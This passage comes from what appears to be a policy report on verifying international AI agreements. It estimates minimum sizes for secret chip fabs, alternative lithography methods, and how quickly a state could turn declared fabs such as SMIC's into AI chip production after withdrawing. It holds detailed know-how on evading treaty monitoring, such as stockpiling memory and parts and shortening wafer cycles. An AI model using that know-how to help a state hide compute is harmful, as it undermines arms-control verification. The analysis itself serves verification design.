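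The estimate that a newcomer would take four and a half to seven years to start production assumes help like that which IBM gave Rapidus and PSMC gave Tata. Without such help or recruits from abroad, a state would have to train its own experts. Weapons designers took five to ten years to train, even with experienced colleagues to learn from. The state could train its experts while it copied lithography machines, which might take just as long. A lack of experts would therefore delay a newcomer most if it could get the tools quickly.

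### Can AI replace process engineers?

Published gains from AI in fabs are modest. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* (August 2026) estimates that generative AI can raise equipment throughput by 3–5%. Language models that answer questions about manuals and past repairs can free up to 20% of maintenance technicians' time, which would save at most 16–24 of the illustrative fab's 80–120 maintenance staff. McKinsey also estimates that automatic checks after a breakdown cut downtime by 30%, or about 15 hours per failure. This would be more valuable in a small fab with only one machine of some types.

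McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a reason to be optimistic. Wang points out that the throughput figure covers selected uses rather than whole fabs, and that a gain at one machine may not make any chip arrive sooner. Semiconductor Engineering's *Building the Core Pillars for AI in Semiconductors* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, says that more than 70% of AI projects in chipmaking stall, mainly because of scattered data and old computer systems.

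These figures mostly describe saving labour in fabs that already work. For a secret fab, it matters more whether AI could help a less experienced team develop a process. McKinsey's closest estimate is that AI could shorten the reviews that boards carry out before approving process changes. These take 9 to 12 months, and AI could cut that by up to 20%, or about two months. A state with no customers to protect could skip much of that review anyway.

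The best experiment on process development is a contest between people and algorithms that engineers at the toolmaker Lam Research published in *Nature* in 2023. Each had to find the right settings for a simulated etching step while spending as little as possible on trial runs. Algorithms working alone beat the best human engineer in fewer than one attempt in twenty. But when that engineer made the early choices and an algorithm did the fine-tuning, the cost was half what the engineer had spent alone. The AI systems of 2026 would probably need less human guidance, because they have extensive knowledge of plasma and chemistry and the algorithms in the contest had none. However, the contest covered only one of the hundreds of steps in a real process.

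Physical delays limit the benefit further, because faster analysis doesn't shorten the time a trial spends in the fab. Suppose a full trial at 7 nm takes 20 weeks in the fab and four weeks of analysis. Even if AI made the analysis instantaneous, the cycle would be only 1.2 times faster, and two to four years of raising yield would become about 1.7 to 3.3 years. AI could save much more by choosing better experiments. If it also halved the number of trials, raising yield would take roughly 10 to 20 months. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has shown such a saving for a complete process.

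AI might help established chipmakers more than newcomers. The maintenance systems that McKinsey describes use records of earlier faults from across a company's network of fabs. Those records contain part of what engineers know from experience, and a state with declared fabs could use them in a secret one. A newcomer would have manuals and textbooks but no records of faults in its own machines.

No AI system is publicly known to have brought a new chip process into production without experienced engineers. But a state that decided to build in late 2026 would not start raising yield until about 2029 or later, and could use whatever AI systems existed by then. Unless an agreement also held back AI progress, a shortage of experts will probably matter less over time.

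## How small could a useful secret fab be?

A secret fab has to be large enough to run every step of its process, to give engineers enough wafers to learn from, and to make a useful number of chips. At 28 nm, the minimum size of the line depends on how many chips the state wants. At 5 nm, a line just large enough for engineers to learn from could make enough chips for a 100,000-H100 cluster in about a year.

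### Three minimum sizes

Since a fab needs at least one tool of every type, the number it needs of each is:

tools = W × s / c, rounded up

Here W is the number of wafer starts per month, s is how many times each wafer passes through that type of tool, and c is how many wafers one tool can process in a month. Suppose tools run 70% of the time, a lithography machine prints 300 wafers an hour, and a 7 nm process without EUV needs 40 exposures per wafer. A line of 2,000 wafer starts per month would need 0.53 of a machine and a line of 1,000 would need 0.26, so each needs one machine. Etching is slower, and if each wafer made 60 passes through one kind of etching machine at 40 wafers an hour, the larger line would need six machines and the smaller line three. A single etching machine could handle about 340 wafer starts a month, which would be the capacity of a line with one tool of each type.

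Engineers also need enough wafers to tell whether a change has helped. Suppose a process has 0.5 killer defects per square centimetre and a new recipe removes a tenth of them. Under the Poisson model, the yield of an H100-sized die rises from 1.7% to 2.6%. To detect that by testing dies, engineers would need about 70 wafers from each recipe, if they accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the improvement. If an inspection machine could count the killer defects directly, they would need only four or five wafers from each, because a wafer has about 350 such defects but only one working die. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, counting defects would require about 21 wafers from each.

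Real wafers vary more than this model assumes, so 25 to 50 wafers is a reasonable size for one experiment. Twenty experiments a month would then take 500 to 1,000 wafers. Engineers could probably manage with half as many at 28 nm, where the process is shorter and each trial takes less time.

The table compares these minimums with the output needed to build a cluster in one year. It uses the earlier wafer counts, including the hypothetical modern chip at 28 nm, and assumes that etching passes fall in proportion to the number of masks. All figures are illustrative wafer starts per month.

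| | 28 nm | 7 nm without EUV | 5 nm with EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity with one tool of each type | 900 | 300 | 400 |
| Needed for learning | 250–500 | 500–1,000 | 500–1,000 |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents in a year, 60% yield | 3,600 | 710 | 220 |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents in a year, 20% yield | 10,800 | 2,100 | 650 |
| 5,000 H100-equivalents in a year, 20% yield | 540 | 110 | 33 |

For a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the required output clearly determines the minimum fab size at 28 nm. At 7 nm, output determines it if the yield is 20%, but the need to learn the process matters about as much if the yield reaches 60%. At 5 nm, learning determines the minimum size in most cases. For a cluster of 5,000, a line with a full set of tools would have spare capacity at every node, so a state that wanted only a small cluster could not save much by building a smaller fab.

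### Tools, space, power and staff

Two research lines use about 19 to 25 square metres per tool, much the same as the very large fab with 2,000 tools described earlier. *CEA-Leti unveils 2,000 sqm cleanroom to drive next-generation semiconductors* (Hornbeck, 2026) describes a French pilot line with more than 80 tools for 300 mm wafers in 2,000 square metres. Tokyo Electron has 80 tools in about 1,500 square metres at a research complex in Albany, New York, according to CSIS's *Albany NanoTech's Potential to Support the National Semiconductor Technology Center*.

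The number of tools does not fall in proportion to output. If that very large fab started 50,000 wafers a month, a 2,000-wafer line scaled down in proportion would have 80 tools. But Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* reports that Rapidus had connected more than 200 tools by June 2025, when it was only running test wafers. Rapidus planned to start production at about 6,000 wafers a month, which is small for a commercial fab at an advanced node.

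The next table gives rough estimates for a line of 1,000 to 2,000 wafer starts per month. The tool counts are judgements based on these cases. The cleanroom areas assume 20 to 25 square metres per tool, and the power figures assume 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per square metre, plus 1 to 2 megawatts for an EUV machine.

| | 28 nm | 7 nm without EUV | 5 nm with EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 80–130 | 150–220 | 150–220 |
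| Cleanroom, square metres | 1,600–3,300 | 3,000–5,500 | 3,000–5,500 |
| Power, megawatts | 2–7 | 5–11 | 6–13 |
| Staff | 200–400 | 300–580 | 300–600 |

The building would be several times larger than the cleanroom. One of the Albany buildings has about 3,900 square metres of cleanroom out of a total of 21,200, according to NY Creates, the non-profit that owns the complex. By that ratio, a 7 nm line would need a building of roughly 16,000 to 30,000 square metres, though a secret fab could leave out some of the offices.

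Halving the output would save far less than half of this, because many tools would just stand idle more often. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus is first Japanese company to install ASML's cutting-edge EUV machine* describes a machine that can process more than 220 wafers an hour, so a 2,000-wafer line with 14 EUV exposures per wafer would use about a quarter of its capacity. Fans, vacuum pumps and furnaces draw power whether or not wafers are passing through. Staff numbers also depend more on the variety of tools than on output. For comparison, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that the chipmaker AMD planned about 1,000 staff and a 24-megawatt energy centre for Fab 36, a full-size plant in Dresden.

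### The research lines at Albany and imec

The Albany complex has a line about the size a secret fab would need. NY Creates' *Infrastructure and Capabilities* lists tools for developing 7 nm and 5 nm processes and a capacity of more than 10,000 complete wafers a year (about 830 a month), or more than 40,000 if the wafers go through only part of the process. If all the complete wafers carried H100-sized dies and 60% of the dies worked, the line would make about 380,000 processors a year. Even at a 5% yield, it would make about 30,000.

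Albany is large enough to make AI processors, but its purpose is to change processes, whereas a production line has to keep a process stable. IBM, toolmakers and universities share the machines for their own experiments, and the process that NY Creates offers for customers' designs is at 65 nm. Albany also has far more staff than a small production line would. NY Creates' *2026 Annual Review* (2026) puts the number at 3,000, including scientists and engineers.

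Imec, a research institute in Leuven, Belgium, works on even newer technology. Imec's *Infrastructure* describes an 8,000-square-metre cleanroom for 300 mm wafers and an extension called NanoIC, which opened in February 2026. Imec rates NanoIC's processes at 3 to 6 on the nine-point technology readiness scale. Level 3 is a first laboratory proof, and level 6 is a demonstrated prototype, which is still well short of regular production.

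The NanoIC pilot line will cost €2.5 billion in total, according to the European Commission's *EU invests €700 million in newly opened NanoIC* (2026). That is more than twice the estimate above for a 2,000-wafer line at 5 nm, even though NanoIC is not meant to make chips in volume, so a pilot line is not a cheap alternative to a fab. But Albany is large enough that an agreement covering only commercial fabs would leave out significant capacity.

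### The NSA's chip plant at Fort Meade

The US National Security Agency (NSA) ran its own small fab at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Microelectronics Chip Manufacturing* (1995) says that commercial chipmakers did not want to meet the agency's security rules and delivery dates for classified chips. The NSA identified the need in 1983, began construction in 1986 and had the plant fully working in January 1991. The auditors put the cost of construction and equipment at about $125 million. Rhea's *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab* gives a later figure of more than $200 million, which may include upgrades.

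The plant had about 1,900 square metres of cleanroom and typically started 1,000 six-inch wafers a month, which have the same total area as about 250 modern wafers. It made chips with features of 500 to 1,000 nm. According to Rhea, 80–90% of small dies worked, but only about 15% of large ones. Orders normally took 12 weeks, but urgent ones could take three. This supports the idea that a small line can process test wafers much faster than usual if it gives them priority.

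The NSA showed that a state can run a small fab for secret chips, but the fab itself was hardly secret. The agency justified the building to Congress, and National Semiconductor, a commercial chipmaker, supplied the equipment and the process. Before 2000 the NSA was looking for more customers at trade conferences.

Keeping the plant up to date proved harder than building it. By 2005 the Defense Science Board had judged it inadequate for classified chips and reported that keeping it near the state of the art was considered prohibitively expensive. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) describes what followed. The Pentagon signed a ten-year contract with IBM, whose fabs later passed to GlobalFoundries. In 2018 GlobalFoundries gave up on nodes below 12 nm, and the military lost its trusted source of the most advanced chips. In 2024 the military awarded Intel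 $3 billion to provide a new one.

The United States could turn to its own chipmakers, an option a cheating state might not have. The US decision is good evidence that a small advanced fab is poor value, but not that one is impossible.

The Pentagon had also paid for a cheaper type of fab. In 1988 it hired Texas Instruments to develop methods for making custom chips in small numbers. Officials expected a fab of this type to cost $30 million, compared with $175 million for a conventional one, and to make 50,000 chips a year. Three defence organisations had considered buying one, but the Department of Defense Inspector General found that none of them still planned to. One had bought only about 200 custom chips in 1993. A state building an AI cluster would need plenty of chips, but nobody has shown that a similar design would work at 7 nm.

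### Japan's half-inch wafers

Japan's Minimal Fab uses half-inch wafers. *Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product* (Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues, 2016) describes tools that are 29 centimetres wide and need no cleanroom, and a goal of cutting investment to a thousandth of a large fab's. SemiMedia's *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production* (2020) gives a starting price of $5.8 million, and the smallest line fits in the area of two tennis courts.

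Such a fab would be easy to hide but useless for large AI processors. The wafer is only 12.5 mm across, according to Yokogawa's *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production*, so an H100's processor die has nearly seven times the wafer's area. Nanoindustry puts the system's output at about 10,000 wafers a week, equal in area to about 75 ordinary 300 mm wafers a month.

Minimal Fab's chips are also far simpler than AI chips. Japan's space agency used the system to make a working prototype with around 1,000 transistors (JAXA, 2019), while Nvidia's 28 nm M40 has 8 billion. Minimal Fab is suited to making sensors, training people and producing small runs of specialised parts.

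### Electron beams and nanoimprint

A state could also try to do without large lithography machines. An electron-beam writer draws a pattern directly on the resist without a mask and can draw lines narrower than 10 nm. It is slow because it has to deliver enough electrons to every exposed point:

time per layer = dose × exposed area / beam current

A 10-nanoampere electron beam would take about 25 days to write one layer on a 300 mm wafer, if the resist needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and the pattern covers 30% of the wafer. A stronger beam would be faster but less sharp, because electrons repel one another.

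The Dutch company Mapper tried to get around this by putting about 65,000 beams in one machine. The machine was designed to expose roughly one wafer an hour at 28 nm, but Mapper went bankrupt in 2018 and ASML bought its intellectual property. A line making 2,000 wafers a month that used such machines for only its ten finest layers would need 40 of them, assuming each ran 70% of the time.

Electron beams make more sense for a very small output. The earlier estimate was that 35 wafers of 28 nm chips could supply a year-long training run at the draft treaty's limit. With 35 layers each, they would need about 1,200 exposures, which one machine of Mapper's design could make in about two and a half months. An ordinary single-beam writer would take more than 80 years.

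Nanoimprint is much faster. A nanoimprint machine presses a patterned stamp into liquid resist, then hardens the resist with ultraviolet light. Canon began selling one for chipmaking in 2023 and says it can print lines 14 nm wide, fine enough for the 5 nm node. Its engineers have reported about 80 wafers an hour from a machine with four stations. At that speed, two machines running 70% of the time could print 40 layers on 2,000 wafers a month.

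The difficulty with nanoimprint is defects, because the stamp touches the wafer. A hard particle can damage the stamp, which then prints the same flaw every time. This is especially bad for AI processors because an H100-sized die fills nearly all of the stamp's area of about 26 by 33 mm, so one flaw in a critical place would ruin every die. If the stamp held six small dies, the same flaw would ruin one in six. Chipmakers have mainly tested nanoimprint for flash memory, which can tolerate some faulty cells, and none has announced volume production of processors with it. In a secret fab, nanoimprint might replace lithography machines on a few layers, but the fab would still need the other 100 or more tools.

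### If dangerous AI needs fewer chips

Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret fabs infeasible today but expect that to change as algorithms improve. Once dangerous AI needs less computing power, a smaller and simpler fab could supply enough chips, and at some point a state could build one secretly. They suggest delaying this by tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

The computing power needed for a given task could fall quickly. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates ranging from a threefold fall each year, the rate used earlier, to a 60-fold one. A task that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents now would take 5,000 after about 2.7 years at the slower rate, or nine months at the faster one.

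But a fab at any one node would not shrink in proportion to falling requirements, because of the minimums for tools and learning. Falling requirements would help the state mainly by making an older node good enough. A 28 nm line needs perhaps 60% as many tools as a 7 nm line and is easier to master. Starting 1,000 wafers a month at a 60% yield, it would make about 28,000 H100-equivalents a year. After a little over a year of progress at the slower rate, those 28,000 would be as useful as 100,000 are today.

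Koopmanschap and Barten argue that hidden clusters would become a harder problem before hidden fabs did. They think even a small fab would be larger and easier to find than a data centre big enough to break the same limit. They judge that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, by their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size and missed the four smaller ones.

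The comparison is right for small clusters of modern chips, but not for chips from an older node. By the estimates above, a 7 nm or 5 nm line would draw as much power as a data centre with about 4,000 to 11,000 H100s, so a fab would stand out more than a cluster of 1,000. But a cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents built from 28 nm chips would draw about 35 megawatts, at least five times as much as the fab that made them. A state that chose 28 nm to simplify its fab would make its cluster harder to hide, unless it used far fewer chips and accepted very slow training.

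A state could also fill a small hidden cluster from the million or so existing chips that might remain untraced, which would be much quicker than building a fab. This supports Koopmanschap and Barten's view that clusters are the more urgent problem, but fabs would still matter. They point out that if no new chips escape control, inspectors need to search for hidden clusters only when the agreement begins. With a secret fab, inspectors would have to keep searching, because the state could replace chips that were found or wore out.

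Barnett also thinks governments can track new chips much more easily than chips already sold. He thinks someone could find a way to make AI chips without huge fabs, but probably not soon, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. He worries more about what happens after someone trains a dangerous model, because training might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but running the finished model might take only a few. A state that stole such a model could probably find enough chips to run it without making any.

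## How quickly could declared fabs be turned to forbidden chips after a state leaves an agreement?

A state that already runs advanced fabs could leave the agreement openly and use its declared fabs to make AI chips, without needing a secret one. If it had prepared well, it could have a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents about eight months after leaving. Without a chip design ready, it would more likely need over two years. Seizing existing AI chips would be far quicker than making new ones.

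### From withdrawal to a working cluster

The table follows an imaginary state from the day it leaves the agreement. Its fabs make phone chips at 7 nm without EUV, and the agreement has kept them from making AI chips. In the fast case, the state also has an AI chip design that works on its process, a set of masks, a stock of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a packaging plant and spare room in its data centres. In the slow case, it has only the fabs and an ordinary memory industry. The durations are illustrative. The wafer and packaging times follow the earlier estimates, and most of the others are judgements.

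| Step | Fast case, weeks | Slow case, weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Ready | 0–52 |
| Making masks | Ready | 52–56 |
| Switching the line | 0–1 | During the design work |
| First wafers pass through the fab | 1–21 | 56–76 |
| Finding faults and correcting masks | Not needed | 76–88 |
| Corrected wafers pass through the fab | Not needed | 88–108 |
| Obtaining HBM | From stock | 0–104 |
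| Packaging and testing | 21–31 | 108–118 |
| Preparing a data centre | Ready | 0–52 |
| Installing servers | 31–35 | 118–122 |

A fab can switch quickly from phone processors to AI processors made on the same process, because both go through the same machines with different masks. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC gave little of its advanced capacity to Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 because phone chips made better business sense, and that this allocation could change quickly.

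In the fast case, the wafer cycle takes 20 of the 35 weeks. The state could shorten it by scrapping the phone wafers already in the fab, so that new wafers spent less time waiting for machines. If the cycle fell to 12 weeks, the cluster would be ready in about six months. But JP Morgan estimates that making and packaging an Ascend takes eight months, a month longer than the figure in the table.

The fast case also needs a large stock of memory. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents takes 200,000 Ascend 950DTs, which need 800,000 HBM stacks. Epoch AI estimates that China could produce enough HBM for about 240,000 of these chips in 2026. At that rate, a state with no stockpile would wait ten months for enough memory, and the whole breakout would take about 13 months. China's HBM output is growing fast, so this delay would be shorter in 2027.

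In the slow case, designing and correcting the chip determines how long the switch takes. The table includes time for one correction, since few chip designs work on the first attempt. If AI halved the initial design time, the chip could be ready for packaging in under 20 months, but the state would still be waiting for memory. An HBM line might take two years because the state would have to add equipment that ordinary memory fabs lack. Patel and colleagues noted in September 2025 that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had not yet built out the tools to convert its ordinary lines.

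Foreign toolmakers would probably stop servicing the fabs as soon as the state left. If the fabs became inoperable within six months, as Patel and colleagues once warned, they would fail before the conversion was finished even in the fast case, so a state planning to leave would have good reason to stock up on spare parts.

An agreement that allowed monitored AI chip production would remove most of the wait. The fabs would already be full of partly finished AI wafers, and the state could keep every chip they produced. At Huawei's estimated 2026 rate, it would get about 73,000 H100-equivalents a month from the start.

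### A year of redirected production at SMIC

SMIC's advanced capacity is uncertain. Patel and colleagues' estimate, which they call conservative, rises from 45,000 wafer starts per month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. But Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gives less than 20,000 for all of China in February, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports the bank UBS's estimate of 30,000 to 50,000, though this appears to include 22 nm and 28 nm production.

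Later evidence fits the lower figures somewhat better. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity to stop limiting Ascend production by the end of 2025. But in July, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) still described that capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. Demand had also grown, so a shortage doesn't prove that capacity was small.

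SMIC has also had trouble getting its machines into working production lines. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in early 2026 that some equipment might sit unused that year because the company had not yet obtained the supporting tools. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, has reportedly started 7 nm production too, but heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. A reasonable range for all of China in late 2026 is 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month.

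The next table gives illustrative figures for how many million H100-equivalents a year of wafers would produce if every wafer carried Ascend 950 dies and the state had enough memory. The yields range from 10% to the 35% implied by Epoch AI's example defect density.

| Wafer starts per month | Basis | 10% yield | 20% yield | 35% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Upper end of Nikkei's figure, early 2026 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
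| 45,000 | Patel and colleagues, end of 2025 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| 60,000 | Patel and colleagues, 2026 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| 80,000 | Patel and colleagues, 2027 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 12.0 |
| 100,000 | Chinese target for 2027–28 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 15.0 |

Patel and colleagues reached a similar result using a different method. They calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, or about 4 million H100-equivalents, if it had enough HBM for all the processors.

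Even the smallest figure in the table is about as large as Huawei's estimated output for 2026. At a 20% yield, supplying a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take one week's wafers at 60,000 wafer starts per month, or three weeks' at 20,000. The dispute over capacity therefore hardly affects how soon the state could have its first large cluster, but it greatly affects what the state could build afterwards.

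In the first year after leaving, the state would get about 2.1 million H100-equivalents instead of a full year's output of 5.1 million, because only wafers started in the first five months would become finished chips by the end of that year.

Limited memory supply would reduce the total further. Supplying memory for 5.1 million H100-equivalents a year would take about 87,000 HBM wafers a month at a 60% yield, nearly three times what analysts expected CXMT to devote to HBM at the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM alone would support only about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. The state could use slower memory with the remaining processors, but they would be less useful for training.

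Power would be another limit, since 5.1 million H100s in a data centre would need about 6 gigawatts and Ascends would need more. The home economy would also lose chips. TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026) reports that SMIC was using 93.7% of its capacity in August and Hua Hong 102.8%, so AI chips would have to displace other customers' orders.

Older lines could also contribute. SMIC expected to add about 40,000 wafers of monthly capacity in 2026, probably mostly at mature nodes. If those wafers were used to make the hypothetical modern 28 nm chip described earlier, they would supply over 90,000 H100-equivalents a month. These chips would have the same problems with power, memory and faults.

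### Who could break out with TSMC's fabs?

TSMC could make far more chips than SMIC. It processes about 1.3 million wafers a month across all its nodes, according to heise online. The world's 3 nm and 5 nm lines, most of which belong to TSMC, finished 1.1 million wafers in the last quarter of 2025. If all those wafers had carried H100 dies at a 60% yield, they would have produced about 42 million processors, with roughly as much computing power as the whole world had in late 2026. Memory makers could have supplied enough memory for only a fraction of them.

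No single government controls everything such a breakout would need. Most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan, their EUV machines come from the Netherlands, and two of the three main HBM makers are South Korean. Taiwan's government would need the cooperation of several other countries to keep the fabs running.

The United States is in a stronger position than it was a few years ago because of TSMC's plants in Arizona. The first plant could make about 9 million H100-class processors a year at its planned 20,000 wafer starts per month and a 60% yield. That is more than SMIC could make with three times as many wafers at a 20% yield. The United States also has Intel's fabs and an HBM maker, Micron. But TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan, so the Arizona plants would eventually fall behind without their parent company.

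China claims Taiwan and could try to seize the fabs there. This would be a poor way to break out quickly, because it would start with a war, and the fabs would then need cooperative engineers and foreign spare parts. China's own chipmakers are much weaker than TSMC, but more of their supply chain is under one government.

Taiwan's status also complicates inspection. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

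### Existing chips and "dry tinder"

The quickest breakout would use chips the state already had. China probably held between one and two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it expelled the inspectors and took control of 100,000 H100s, it could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours and reach 10^26 in a month.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would make it somewhat harder for a state that leaves to train AI on its existing chips. It would gather AI chips into declared sites, where other states could watch them and disable them if necessary. It would also let inspectors restrict the network links between chips, since training needs much faster links than running a model. A state would then have to rewire a cluster before training on it, which might take weeks. So new production would matter most if other states had disabled the existing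 chips or the agreement had kept the stock small.

Some proposals would instead let the stock grow. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, is a proposed deal in which the United States and China pause advances in AI software but keep building chips. It aims to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the growing stock of chips would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal broke down. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

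Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's own figures, in which the world's computing power under Plan A would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase made an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster). More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start one.

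Plan A would let each side destroy the other's computing power if the other breaks the agreement. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular permission codes from the rival to keep running. Davidson doubts that the victim of a violation would carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centres in return. The victim would also have to destroy the violator's fabs, or the violator could soon replace its chips.

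How much this matters depends on what would happen without the deal. Davidson accepts that faster progress adds little risk if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly end in disaster anyway. But the deal could make things much worse if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented the explosion. The exact speeds are speculative because no one has measured how an intelligence explosion would depend on computing power.

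He would rather ban new chips and fabs at first and let software improve slowly. The main drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware, and that larger models may be easier to make safe than more efficient ones. His best argument is that a government can permit more fabs later but would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. That argument is especially persuasive for fabs, because they take years to build and remain useful for much longer than the chips they make.

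### Building under the treaty, then leaving

Scher and colleagues worry that a state could join their agreement, build an AI chip industry with other members' help, and then withdraw. AI chips typically last only a few years, but a fab could keep making new ones long after the state had left. Their draft therefore controls chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. Members could normally sell each other AI chips, but the United States and China would both have to approve each transfer of equipment for making them, based partly on how likely the buyer was to withdraw. Sales of either to non-members would normally be refused.

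The draft would also let its governing council cap annual AI chip production, so that members could replace old chips and expand modestly but not build up a stockpile or excess capacity. But a cap on AI chips doesn't limit phone-chip production at the same node, and a phone-chip line can switch to AI chips in about a week. To limit the capacity available for a breakout, the council would have to cap all advanced chipmaking or control the HBM and packaging that AI chips need.

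A notice period could give other states some warning. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, but mainly to help members respond to an outsider. He imagines a non-member that has acquired enough chips to match the agreement's limit on training and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt data centre would take 12. Members with a four-month notice period could therefore free themselves from the limit before the outsider was ready. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

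The same notice period would give little protection against a member that wanted to break out. Four months is shorter than one 7 nm wafer cycle, but if the state could start wafers when it gave notice, the first would be nearly finished when the period ended. If it could only design chips and make masks during those months, it would still have finished two of the steps that make the slow case slower than the fast one. An agreement would need to freeze chip production and memory stocks as soon as a state gave notice.

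A longer notice period would give more warning, but it would also make loyal members wait longer while an outsider caught up. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice, which made sense because battleships took years to build. Two years' notice would suit fabs for the same reason but would be far too long for a data centre.

The withdrawal of North Korea, the only state to have left the NPT, shows how little a notice period can achieve. The treaty requires three months' notice, not the six that Finke gives. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, after expelling the IAEA's inspectors, it announced that it was leaving and that only one day of notice remained. It blamed hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. Many other members don't recognise the withdrawal, but North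 Korea still tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Other states had more than three years to act after the announcement, so the problem was not a lack of warning.

### What could lengthen a breakout?

The fast case of eight months is shorter than the one-year target in the Iran deal. The table lists judgement-based estimates of how much time different measures might add to those eight months. The times can't simply be added together because many of the delays would overlap.

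| Measure | Time added | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping or tightly capping AI chip production | Up to 8 months, compared with allowing it | Fewer chips for permitted AI |
| Capping HBM output and stocks | 5–19 months | Fewer chips for permitted AI, little effect on phones |
| Limiting tool transfers | None for existing 7 nm fabs; 6–10 years or more for a state that must copy its lithography machines | Keeps chipmaking in the countries that already have it |
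| Storing tools under seal | 6–18 months | Idle fabs and fewer phone chips |
| Dismantling tools | 2–4 years, or longer if no one will sell replacements | Permanent loss of the fabs |
| Joint control of existing chips | Up to 8 months for a state with fabs | Each state depends on rivals for its computing power |

Capping HBM looks like the best trade-off. The lower estimate of five months assumes the state keeps an HBM line like China's in 2026 but has no stockpile. The upper estimate assumes it has to build an HBM line. Most HBM already goes into AI chips, so a cap would do little harm outside AI. A state could still use slower memory, so inspectors would need to watch for AI processors designed to work without HBM.

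Dismantling tools would add more time but cost far more. At the earlier estimate of $300 million per 1,000 wafer starts per month, 60,000 starts of 7 nm capacity would cost about $18 billion to replace. Replacing the world's 3 nm and 5 nm lines would cost well over $100 billion, and makers of phones and computers would lose even more. Storing the tools under seal would preserve most of their value, but a state could break the seals on the day it left the agreement. It would then need time to reinstall the tools and restore a good yield. Storing the tools in another country would prevent the state from breaking the seals, but few states would agree to it.

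Scher and colleagues also considered destroying existing AI chips. They accept that this would slow a breakout, because a state would first have to make new chips, but they doubt the extra time is worth losing all the chips' permitted uses. Their draft relies on monitoring instead.

Measures aimed at fabs would add little if a state could seize a large stock of working chips, so joint control would have to cover those chips too. Built-in locks could let other states switch the chips off remotely, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that locks secure enough to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could then fit them to existing chips in one to two years. Until then, other states would need inspectors on site and some way to disable the data centres by force.

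## Would secret chip production matter before it was detected?

A secret fab would probably come too late to matter in an agreement that lasted only a few years, and hiding existing chips would be much quicker than building one. A secret fab would matter more in an agreement that kept legal chip production low for decades. If governments found secret fabs about as quickly as they have found secret nuclear sites, a cheating state would have roughly a 20–60% chance of making its first 100,000 H100-equivalents unnoticed.

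### What researchers think is feasible

Three works on verification discuss secret chip production directly. All three consider it unlikely for now, and none measures how hard it would be.

In a single sentence in an appendix, Scher and Thiergart write that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult" and that international rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. They don't directly give a reason, but they do say that only hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip manufacturing, and that a state would struggle to build advanced chip production without them. The need for these experts is a serious obstacle mainly for states that are new to chipmaking. Scher and Thiergart also rate intelligence gathering against unregistered fabs as highly feasible within a year, but this rating only covers how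 soon agencies could start looking and doesn't estimate how often they would succeed.

Koopmanschap and Barten call covert fabs for frontier chips infeasible today and expect them to remain so for some years. They base this partly on how few companies make advanced processors, HBM and EUV machines. That concentration means inspectors would have few declared sites to watch, but it is weaker evidence that a state couldn't build a small plant outside that supply chain, as China's production of 7 nm chips without EUV suggests. Their only argument against such a plant is the complexity and size of fabs, since their measured results all concern data centres.

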